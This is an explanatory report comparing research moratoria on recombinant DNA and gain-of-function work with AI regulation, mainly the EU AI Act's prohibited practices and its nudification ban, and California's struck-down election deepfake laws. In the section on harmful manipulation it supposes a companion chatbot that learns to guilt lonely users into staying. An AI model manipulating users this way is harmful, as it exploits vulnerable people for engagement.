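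NIH (1976) issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they applied at once to its own laboratories and to the scientists it funded. *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a Federal Register notice, describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded, but the guidelines did not bind privately funded laboratories (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

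NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions. Experience and direct tests supported the change. In one test, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. The participants at Asilomar had recommended starting with strict standards and adjusting them as knowledge improved.

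The guidelines still exist, but in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

### The complaint about Asilomar

Most of the people who decided how to regulate recombinant DNA wanted to use it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Some of them also had money at stake. In November 1974, between the letter and the meeting, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique of two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

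Critics also objected to the agenda, which the organisers limited to laboratory safety, setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The summary statement is about containment and mentions neither subject.

Defenders reply that the scientists had asked for limits on themselves before any government did, and that few outsiders then understood the risks. A narrow agenda also let 150 people reach an agreement in a few days. Nobody in 1975 could alter human genes in any useful way, so that debate could wait, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibited germ weapons. The public got a say in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents reviewed them. The board let the work go ahead with some extra precautions.

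These replies are fairly convincing on ethics but much weaker on weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the convention, and Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but its secret weapons programme later developed antibiotic-resistant strains of plague, according to people who worked in it. The claim that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium can only apply to open research, because nobody could check secret research.

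### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, and the controversy is about work that makes pathogens more dangerous. In 2011 two laboratories revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread more easily among mammals. They wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, while critics feared an accident or that the work would show others how to make a weapon. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted more than eight months, as *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts.

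After a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the U.S. government stopped new federal funding on 17 October for projects that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the pause applied to every federal agency, so a scientist refused by one agency could not take the same project to another.

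Scientists could still study natural viruses, unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. Computer modelling and work on isolated genes were exempt, and an agency head could approve any project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. In a Q&A that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped the work it paid for under contract but had only asked scientists with existing grants or private funding to pause.

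Officials had trouble deciding which projects the pause covered. NIH first identified 18 that might fall under it. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number at 21 and said that 10 of them had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told a government advisory board that her stop-work order covered projects tracking circulating flu viruses (KBIA, 2014). The November document then stated that most surveillance should continue.

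The government had hoped to finish its review in less than a year, but the pause lasted three years and two months. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Collins did not think this changed much, because NIH had continued to fund some of these experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Scientists who had opposed the work still doubted that its benefits outweighed its risks.

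### From suspension to a funding ban

The argument returned after Covid-19, which some people blame on a laboratory. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research until the government had a new policy. In June NIH ended its support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy about pandemics, since it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

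The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that is intended to produce any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of doing so. These outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The prohibition applies only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, but this policy can apply to any pathogen. An independent board must review borderline projects. Unlike the 2014 pause, the policy is a ban, though only on funding and not on the research itself.

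Enforcement is much stricter than in 2014. Scientists must state in writing whether their project is covered, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities that take such funding must also report dangerous work that somebody else pays for. A private laboratory with no federal money has no such duty, and according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all of this research would take legislation.

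Software faces looser limits than laboratory work. Someone may design a new pathogen on a computer without breaking the funding rule, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. The restrictions otherwise begin when a laboratory proposes to make the pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will have a group of agencies monitor AI in biology instead of barring funds for it.

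The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that the policy was meant to scare people away from all infectious-disease research. Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such work, thinks the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Scientists who could lose five years of funding will probably interpret it strictly.

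The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. The 120-day deadline passed on 17 November 2026. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described the suspended NIH projects as paused and listed no NIH guidance on the policy. The pause was supposed to last until the government had a policy, but it has now continued for four months after the policy was published.

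### Why the first halt went better

The 1974 moratorium had a clearer boundary than the later rules. A biologist could usually tell whether an experiment was Type 1 or Type 2 by checking whether its ingredients included a resistance gene, a toxin gene or DNA from an animal virus. The later rules depend on what an experiment is likely to produce, which is often what the scientist is trying to find out. That explains much of the confusion over surveillance and tuberculosis. However, a list of ingredients misses any danger that the people who wrote it did not foresee.

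Compliance was also fairly easy to see in the 1970s, even without inspectors, because few laboratories could do the work, their scientists knew each other, and anyone who broke the moratorium could hardly publish the result. In 2014 officials instead had grant records, from which they could learn a lot about the projects they funded but very little about others.

The two halts also ended for different reasons. Asilomar ended most of the first because scientists had a plausible way to contain the organisms, and later tests supported their judgement. The 2014 pause could end as soon as the government adopted a policy, even if the scientific dispute was unresolved, which may help explain why the dispute came back.

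The first halt delayed some experiments by seven months, and the strict rules that followed slowed cancer-virus research for longer. The biotechnology industry still got started, and Genentech's scientists had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. The 2014 pause affected about 21 projects, roughly half of which got exceptions. The present suspension, of 40 projects for well over a year, looks more damaging, partly because it affects research on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Nobody can weigh these delays against the accidents prevented, because nobody knows whether there would have been any.

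### What carries over to AI

Only a few companies can train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and they need huge data centres that are hard to hide. An agreement among these companies' leaders could therefore cover most of the leading work, much as the Berg letter did for recombinant DNA. A limit on the computing used in training would also work like the 1974 list of ingredients, since a developer can check it before starting.

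AI's commercial position is very different from that of recombinant DNA in 1975, when Berg and colleagues could write that the technique had "as yet" no practical application. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month AI pause was addressed to companies that already had customers, investors and rivals. Governments also see AI as a source of military and economic power, so each has reason to suspect that others would secretly continue during a pause. The Soviet plague strains show that such a suspicion can be correct.

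A US president also could not simply repeat the 2014 pause for AI. That pause worked through research grants, but private investors fund frontier AI, so a binding halt would need other legal powers and probably a new law.

The biggest difference between AI and recombinant DNA research may be that AI has no agreed method of containment. At Asilomar, the scientists could restart work because they had weakened bacteria and sealed rooms, and wanted the organisms to stay inside. AI companies usually train models so that millions of strangers can use them. Developers can filter a model's answers and restrict access, but they have no equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory. It is therefore hard to write a condition that both sides would accept for ending an AI moratorium.

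## The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, permanently forbids a short list of practices, set out in Article 5, but lets companies build ever more powerful models. Because the EU has not paused AI development, it has not had to decide when a pause should end. Eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Two more, on fake intimate images and on child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026.

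Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that Article 5 bans particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, Article 5 prohibits a supermarket from using cameras to read its employees' emotions, but not its customers'.

Most of the prohibitions make it illegal to supply such a system in the EU, put it into service, or use it. The Act calls the supplier a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system a "deployer", and either can break the law. Under Article 2, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also covers providers based outside the EU. The ban on live facial recognition by the police covers only use, so manufacturers can still sell the equipment.

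The European Commission published guidelines on the first eight prohibitions on 4 February 2025. They are meant to help national authorities apply the rules consistently, according to DLA Piper (2025), but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the rules are interpreted. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, reports that the Commission recommended judging each case in its context and following the precautionary principle, which Sunstein thought gave no guidance. Article 5 itself is less precautionary than that suggests, because each prohibition has several conditions and a practice must meet all of them to be prohibited.

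### The shorter prohibitions

Five of the original eight prohibitions are fairly simple to state.

| Practice | What Article 5 forbids | What it leaves legal |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerability | Using a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to | Influence that does no such harm, such as an app that coaxes children to read |
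| Predicting crime | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Helping an officer assess facts that already link a suspect to a crime |
| Scraping faces | Building or enlarging a facial recognition database by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Searching for pictures of one particular person |
| Reading emotions | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education from their faces, voices or other biometric data | Medical and safety uses |
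| Sorting people by their bodies | Using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling a lawfully acquired set of images, for instance to check that it includes enough dark-skinned faces |

The ban on predicting crime applies only to forecasts based "solely" on a person's profile or personality traits, so a police force might avoid the ban by adding a relevant fact about the person's conduct. The Act does not specify how much that fact has to matter.

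### Harmful manipulation

The first prohibition applies only when four conditions are met. The AI system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

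Suppose a shopping app shows a false countdown to hurry customers into buying a €20 lamp. The countdown is deceptive and may well change what they do, but the loss is too small to count as significant harm, so the case would fall under ordinary consumer law. A system that imitates a grandson's voice and persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings would probably meet all four conditions.

The guidelines' other examples, indexed by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados (2025), include coaching that exploits the user, fraudulent marketing, and systems that take advantage of emotional dependence. Significant harm can mean injury or death, a serious effect on health, or the destruction of property.

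The ban on manipulative AI can apply even if a company does not intend the harm. A companion chatbot trained to keep people talking might learn to make lonely users feel guilty about leaving, because they then stay longer. If some of them became seriously ill as a result, the company could be liable, though its lawyers would surely argue that the chatbot's techniques were not "purposefully" manipulative.

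This prohibition targets an act rather than a message, because it restricts how a system influences people, whatever opinion it promotes. An honest argument remains legal however persuasive it is, and the same deceptive technique is illegal whether it is used to sell vitamins or to promote a political party.

The third condition is probably the hardest to prove, because an authority has to show what somebody would have done without the manipulation. The best evidence may come from the company's own experiments. Technology companies often show a new feature to some users and withhold it from others, and comparing the two groups could show how much the feature changed people's decisions.

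### Social scoring

People usually associate social scoring with China's efforts to rate the trustworthiness of citizens and businesses. The EU's ban applies to companies as well as governments, but it does not forbid all scoring.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

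A letting agency that rejected tenants because taxi drivers had given them low ratings would probably break the rule, since behaviour in a taxi is unrelated to renting a flat. A town that refused a family public housing for ten years over a few unpaid parking fines would be punishing them disproportionately. A bank may still refuse a loan to someone who has defaulted on three others. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that credit scoring that falls outside the prohibition counts as "high-risk", so it is legal but must meet extra requirements.

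The word "unrelated" is hard to interpret. A lender with enough data might find that people who charge their phones at night repay more reliably. The habit would then help predict repayment, but most people would still say it has nothing to do with a loan. If predictive value were enough to make two settings related, the prohibition would cover little beyond badly designed scores. The text fits better with the view that people should be able to foresee where information about them will be used against them.

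A Dutch scandal shows why the second kind of bad treatment matters. The Netherlands' tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Both the data and the treatment concerned benefits, so a rule about unrelated settings alone might have missed the case. But demanding huge repayments from innocent families was unjustified, and a similar system would be in serious legal trouble now.

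### Live facial recognition by the police

The most disputed prohibition concerns "real-time remote biometric identification", in which the police point cameras at a public place and software compares the faces of everyone who passes with a list of people they are looking for. Unlocking a phone with your face is different, because the owner takes part and the phone only checks whether the face matches the owner's.

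Police in the EU may not do this in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding a missing person, or a particular victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime for which the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

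The list of crimes includes terrorism, murder, rape and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage.

Even then, the country concerned must have passed a law allowing such searches. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and nobody may use a match alone to justify a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

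Critics, including many European digital-rights groups, argue that these exceptions greatly weaken the ban. To find one missing child in a railway station, the software has to scan every passenger. Once a city has bought the cameras and trained its officers, lawmakers need only pass an amendment to extend the list of crimes. A "foreseeable" terrorist threat could also last for years if the term is interpreted broadly.

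The objection is too strong when applied to live scanning. In London, which is outside the EU, police regularly park vans on shopping streets and compare passers-by with a long list of wanted people. A police force in the EU could not lawfully do that to catch shoplifters, and could not do it for any purpose unless its national parliament had passed a law allowing it.

The critics have a much better case about recorded footage. Article 5 covers only identification without significant delay. According to the guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place, so the ban does not cover police who search the recordings the next day. The Act treats such searches as high-risk and requires permission for them, but the 2026 law that added the two newest prohibitions also postponed the high-risk rules, which will not apply to this group of systems until 2 December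 2027. Until then, data-protection law still restricts the police, but the AI Act adds very little.

Hungary came close to testing the boundary between live identification and searches of recorded images. In March 2025 its parliament allowed bans on events such as Budapest Pride and let the police use facial recognition for petty offences, including attending a banned march. The maximum fine for attending was about €500, far below Article 5's threshold of a four-year prison sentence, so live identification of the marchers would have been illegal. But the Hungarian system used still images that officers sent to a forensic institute. Civil-liberties groups argued that it could return names quickly enough to count as live. The march went ahead in June with a very large crowd, and the police later said they would not pursue participants. It therefore remains uncertain how fast a search of recorded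 images has to be before the ban applies.

Whatever the courts decide about that, demonstrators will find it hard to tell whether the police will identify them within a minute or the following week. The difference matters little to anyone who stays home for fear of being identified.

### Exclusions, fines and enforcement

The Act does not apply to AI systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the guidelines, a company that sells the same face-recognition system to an intelligence service and to the police must therefore comply with the Act. A government could still weaken the facial-recognition ban by describing ordinary policing as national security.

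The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system is put on the market or into service, but not trials in real-world conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum sees an inconsistency between this exemption and the guidelines, which count a company's in-house development as putting a system into service and so would bring it under the Act. A company that builds an emotion-reading tool and tests it on its own staff can't be sure when the testing becomes illegal.

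People who use AI for purely personal reasons are outside the Act too, though whoever supplied the system to them is not.

An authority can fine an offender up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in sales, the limit is €7 billion. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

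The first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and authorities gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2025. About a year after the prohibitions began, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. The bans may still have had an effect, since a company that quietly drops a plan after talking to its lawyers leaves no public record. There may also have been little demand in Europe for some of the worst practices.

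Dividing responsibility among several bodies probably slowed things down as well. Ireland's plan gave financial services to the central bank, emotion recognition at work to an employment body, and parts of the rest to the media and data-protection regulators. Each authority then needs its own expertise, and someone with a complaint first has to work out where to send it.

Some of the same conduct was already illegal under data-protection law. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the decision was unlawful. The AI Act lets regulators impose larger fines on such a company but gives them no better way to collect the money.

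### The ban on nudification tools

The two newest prohibitions come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law mostly meant to simplify and delay other parts of the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and companies had until 2 December to adapt. The Commission's original proposal did not change the list of prohibited practices, but members of the European Parliament and several governments pressed to add to it. Public attention grew after people used xAI's chatbot Grok in early 2026 to make sexualised fakes of women and children.

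Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the law, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived gap in EU law on deepfakes and that the Omnibus was a chance to fill it. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the legislators had rushed, and noted that the Act already has a procedure for reviewing the list, under Article 112. EDRi did not dispute the ban's purpose, but a quicker process leaves less time to find problems in the wording.

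The new point (ba) of Article 5 covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person depicted has given consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" for that generation or manipulation. Agreeing to be in a holiday photograph is not consent to a fake nude made from it, and a model's consent to one explicit image does not extend to another.

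Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The definition comes from an older EU directive and includes realistic images of children who do not exist, the kind of material that the US Supreme Court protected in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. An exception applies where national law recognises a right to produce the material, as it may for police investigations. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes safety testing in that exception, so a researcher can check whether a model produces abuse images without the ministerial permission that Britain requires.

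A provider breaks either rule if its system is intended for making the forbidden material, as a nudification app is. It also does so if a system built for something else can produce the material without significant technical modification, as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the provider has failed to build in adequate safeguards. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, points out that this second condition extends the rules to general image generators and chatbots. A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so an advertising agency that makes car posters with a badly protected generator does not break them.

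According to its introduction, the law should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. It is therefore much narrower than Britain's offence of possessing a generator of child abuse images.

Point (ba) does not apply to cartoons, nudes of unidentifiable people, or pictures in which the intimate parts are covered and no sexual activity is shown. It also allows brightening an existing nude photograph or changing its background, as long as the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. Medical images are generally legal with the patient's consent, and doctors do not need consent in an emergency.

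The exemption for partly clothed pictures leaves a large gap. Many of the Grok pictures put women in bikinis. Such a picture can humiliate a woman in front of her colleagues almost as badly as a fake nude, but point (ba) covers it only if it exposes her buttocks or another listed part of the body, or shows sexual activity. The legislators drew the line there because a ban on all unwelcome pictures of people in swimwear would also have covered clothing apps, holiday photos and a good deal of satire.

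The Act doesn't cover purely personal activity, so the new rules probably don't apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, though they do apply to the company that supplied the app. The teenager's conduct is a matter for national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such images, but it doesn't require them to punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it.

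### How much protection is enough?

According to the legislators, a provider can remove explicit pictures from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and results, and respond to reports of abuse. These safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material.

The article itself is stricter, because it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, though neither passage sets a numerical threshold. On a widely used system, a filter that stopped 99.9% of a million attempts would still let a thousand fakes through. That might count as a sufficient reduction, but a victim could reasonably deny that it was reliable prevention.

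The vagueness could lead to over-blocking. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and often doesn't show whether the person is real. Providers risk a very large fine if they allow an illegal image, but only a customer's annoyance if they refuse a legal one. Their safest policy is to refuse anything close to nudity, including life drawing, illustrations for a leaflet on breast cancer, and an adult performer's edits to her own pictures.

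The legislators anticipated a free-expression challenge. They concede that the prohibitions interfere with expression but call the interference proportionate, because the prohibitions cover only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented and require only reasonable safeguards from providers of general tools. A European court would also ask whether a milder rule would be enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gives the likely answer in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, where she says that removing a picture after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

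The complaint about vagueness is justified. The prediction of over-blocking is more doubtful, because the big commercial services refused most requests for nudity long before the law required it, and anyone a chatbot refuses can still draw, photograph or publish a nude. There is also evidence that filters block too little, as Köver notes that people can get around OpenAI's and Google's.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to deal with because their developers can't add a filter to copies already on other people's computers. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, warned that making these developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The final law takes some account of this. Under it, a developer's corrective measures are judged in light of how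 the developer released the system. According to Köver, someone who deliberately strips the protections from an open model also becomes responsible for the result as a new system.

The meaning of "significant technical modification" is still unclear. Hobbyists can retrain an open image model on a few dozen pictures in an afternoon. If that counts as significant, the original developer is probably safe, but if it doesn't, hardly any developer could release a capable image model with confidence. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so companies have had to comply with the law before the guidelines are final.

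### The first day

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The traffic-measurement firm Similarweb estimates that the websites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU.

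The check was joint work with Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the research. Only one site, governed by Estonian law, seemed to be gone.

The researchers also checked whether the sites would refuse a picture. To avoid undressing a real person without consent, they uploaded a photorealistic image of someone who did not exist. None of the ten sites they tested rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing it without asking for payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The main protection seemed to be a box or pop-up in which users confirmed that they had consent.

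Indicator's test used an invented person, who is not "identifiable", so the fake nudes it produced were legal and the test only came close to catching the sites breaking the law. In theory, a site could recognise real people and demand proof of consent only from them. That seems very unlikely, and a tick-box is hard to reconcile with the legislators' demand that tools made for intimate images reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Still, the Greens went a little beyond the evidence when they announced that no tested site had effective protection. Mantzarlis wrote only that it was unclear whether the sites could prevent abuse, and suggested giving regulators either full access to how the sites process uploads or a legal way to test them with real photographs donated for the purpose.

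A website is unlikely to disappear on the day a ban begins, because an authority must first open a case, hear the company and reach a decision. The October traffic is more useful as a baseline. If the sites still draw six million visits a month from the EU in late 2027, the ban will have failed to achieve its purpose. Lena Schilling, a Green politician and herself a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

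In some member states, it was unclear who would enforce the prohibitions. Austria had yet to name a responsible authority, according to the Greens. Germany has given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems such as Grok, where one company or group builds both the model and the product, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities are therefore usually responsible for small nudification sites that run on somebody else's model, and they may be unable to find the owners.

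The fines will do little to deter such an owner. Because smaller firms face the lower of the two limits, a site with €1 million in annual sales risks at most €70,000. An authority can also order the system off the market, but an anonymous operator can ignore the order or reopen under another name.

Pressure on the companies whose services the sites use may work better. Indicator found that the sites relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and it saw advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. The act applies to these companies, which have offices in Europe and a great deal to lose there.

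In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) proposed going further by imposing duties on payment firms, hosting companies and the registrars that sell web addresses. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated sexual images of themselves online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which placed a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. Because these pages don't generate anything themselves, Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover them explicitly.

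McNamara said of the ban that "we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). But at least two of the nudification websites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If an authority shuts those two sites, anyone who has downloaded the model can start another.

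## California's election deepfake laws and why a court struck them down

The EU's newest prohibitions cover sexual deepfakes but not political ones. In 2024, California passed two laws against deceptive election content, one for the platforms that host it and another for the people who spread it. A federal judge ruled against both in August 2025, finding that the platform law conflicted with a federal statute and that the law for people who spread the content violated the First Amendment. The judge accepted the charge of state censorship only in the second ruling.

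### A parody of Kamala Harris

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire" and called her critics sexist and racist. Kohls had labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the non-profit law firm that represents him.

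Elon Musk reposted the video on X, the social network he owns. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 on 17 September, and Kohls's lawyers filed suit minutes later. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert, and the platforms X and Rumble brought their own cases, which all went to Judge John Mendez in Sacramento. Newsom's remark did not help the state's case, because it tied the laws to a joke about his own party's candidate.

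### What the two laws required

Both laws applied to "materially deceptive" content, meaning sound or images digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would mistake them for an authentic record.

AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing such content with malice in the 120 days before an election if it showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something they had not, and was "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials, ballots and voting machines that were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received the content could sue the person who distributed it, even someone who had only reposted it, for a court order, damages and legal fees. Satire was legal only if labelled as manipulated for satire or parody. On a video, the label had to stay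 up throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text on screen.

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million Californian users to let users report deceptive election content, reply to reports within 36 hours, and remove or label whatever met the law's definition. The deadline for removal was 72 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. If a platform left a video up, the politician in it or a government lawyer could ask a court to order its removal. The judge found that at least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 election cycle and that the country might have several hundred thousand elected officials, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), so the workload might have been large.

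Neither law was applied long enough to show whether it would have reduced deception or how much satire it would have removed. AB 2839 took effect immediately, but Mendez suspended nearly all of it on 2 October 2024. The docket in Pollard's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) shows that California repeatedly agreed not to enforce AB 2655 while the case continued.

### Why AB 2655 failed

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, bars anyone from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. If someone libels a neighbour on X, the neighbour can sue the author but not X. Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, which is called preemption.

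On 5 August 2025 Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 preempted all of AB 2655. Courthouse News reported that he saw no need to decide the free-speech arguments and that the ruling covered only X and Rumble, the two platforms in the case. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) also gives Section 230 preemption as the only ground. X had argued that the law would force it to censor its users, but it won on Section 230's rule about who is liable.

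California appealed on 19 September 2025. According to X's brief, the state argues that platforms do not act as publishers under AB 2655 because they have no choice about what to remove. The state also argues that the law does not require platforms to search for fakes, and that a platform would be liable for disobeying a statute rather than for publishing anything.

X replies that Section 230 exists largely to stop governments from taking such choices away from platforms. It says a compulsory reporting system is a form of monitoring, and notes that platforms also had to find and remove copies of videos they had already taken down. X's reply to the state's last argument seems the strongest. If Section 230 did not cover claims that a platform disobeyed a statute, a state could get around it by writing any claim against a platform into a statute. California is right that answering reports is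 much less work than searching every post, but Section 230's immunity does not depend on how much work a law creates.

Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled since. Even if California loses, Congress could impose a similar duty, because it can amend Section 230. It imposed such a duty for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A federal rule on political fakes would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which Mendez did not apply to AB 2655.

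### Why AB 2839 was content-based

He did apply it to AB 2839. His 29 August opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) finds the law content-based because it singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting, and because it treated false depictions differently from true ones.

Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe would have been illegal, but one of the candidate rescuing a drowning child would not, because it could only help the candidate. The law also treated speakers differently. With a disclaimer, candidates could publish fakes of themselves and broadcasters could show deceptive content, but other people could not.

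Judge Mendez's finding that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint is debatable. The law protected Republicans and Democrats alike, and defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods. The finding mattered because California wanted Mendez to weigh the law's legitimate uses against its illegitimate ones, as the Supreme Court had told judges to do in a 2024 case on social media laws. He answered that viewpoint bias in a law's text affects every use of it.

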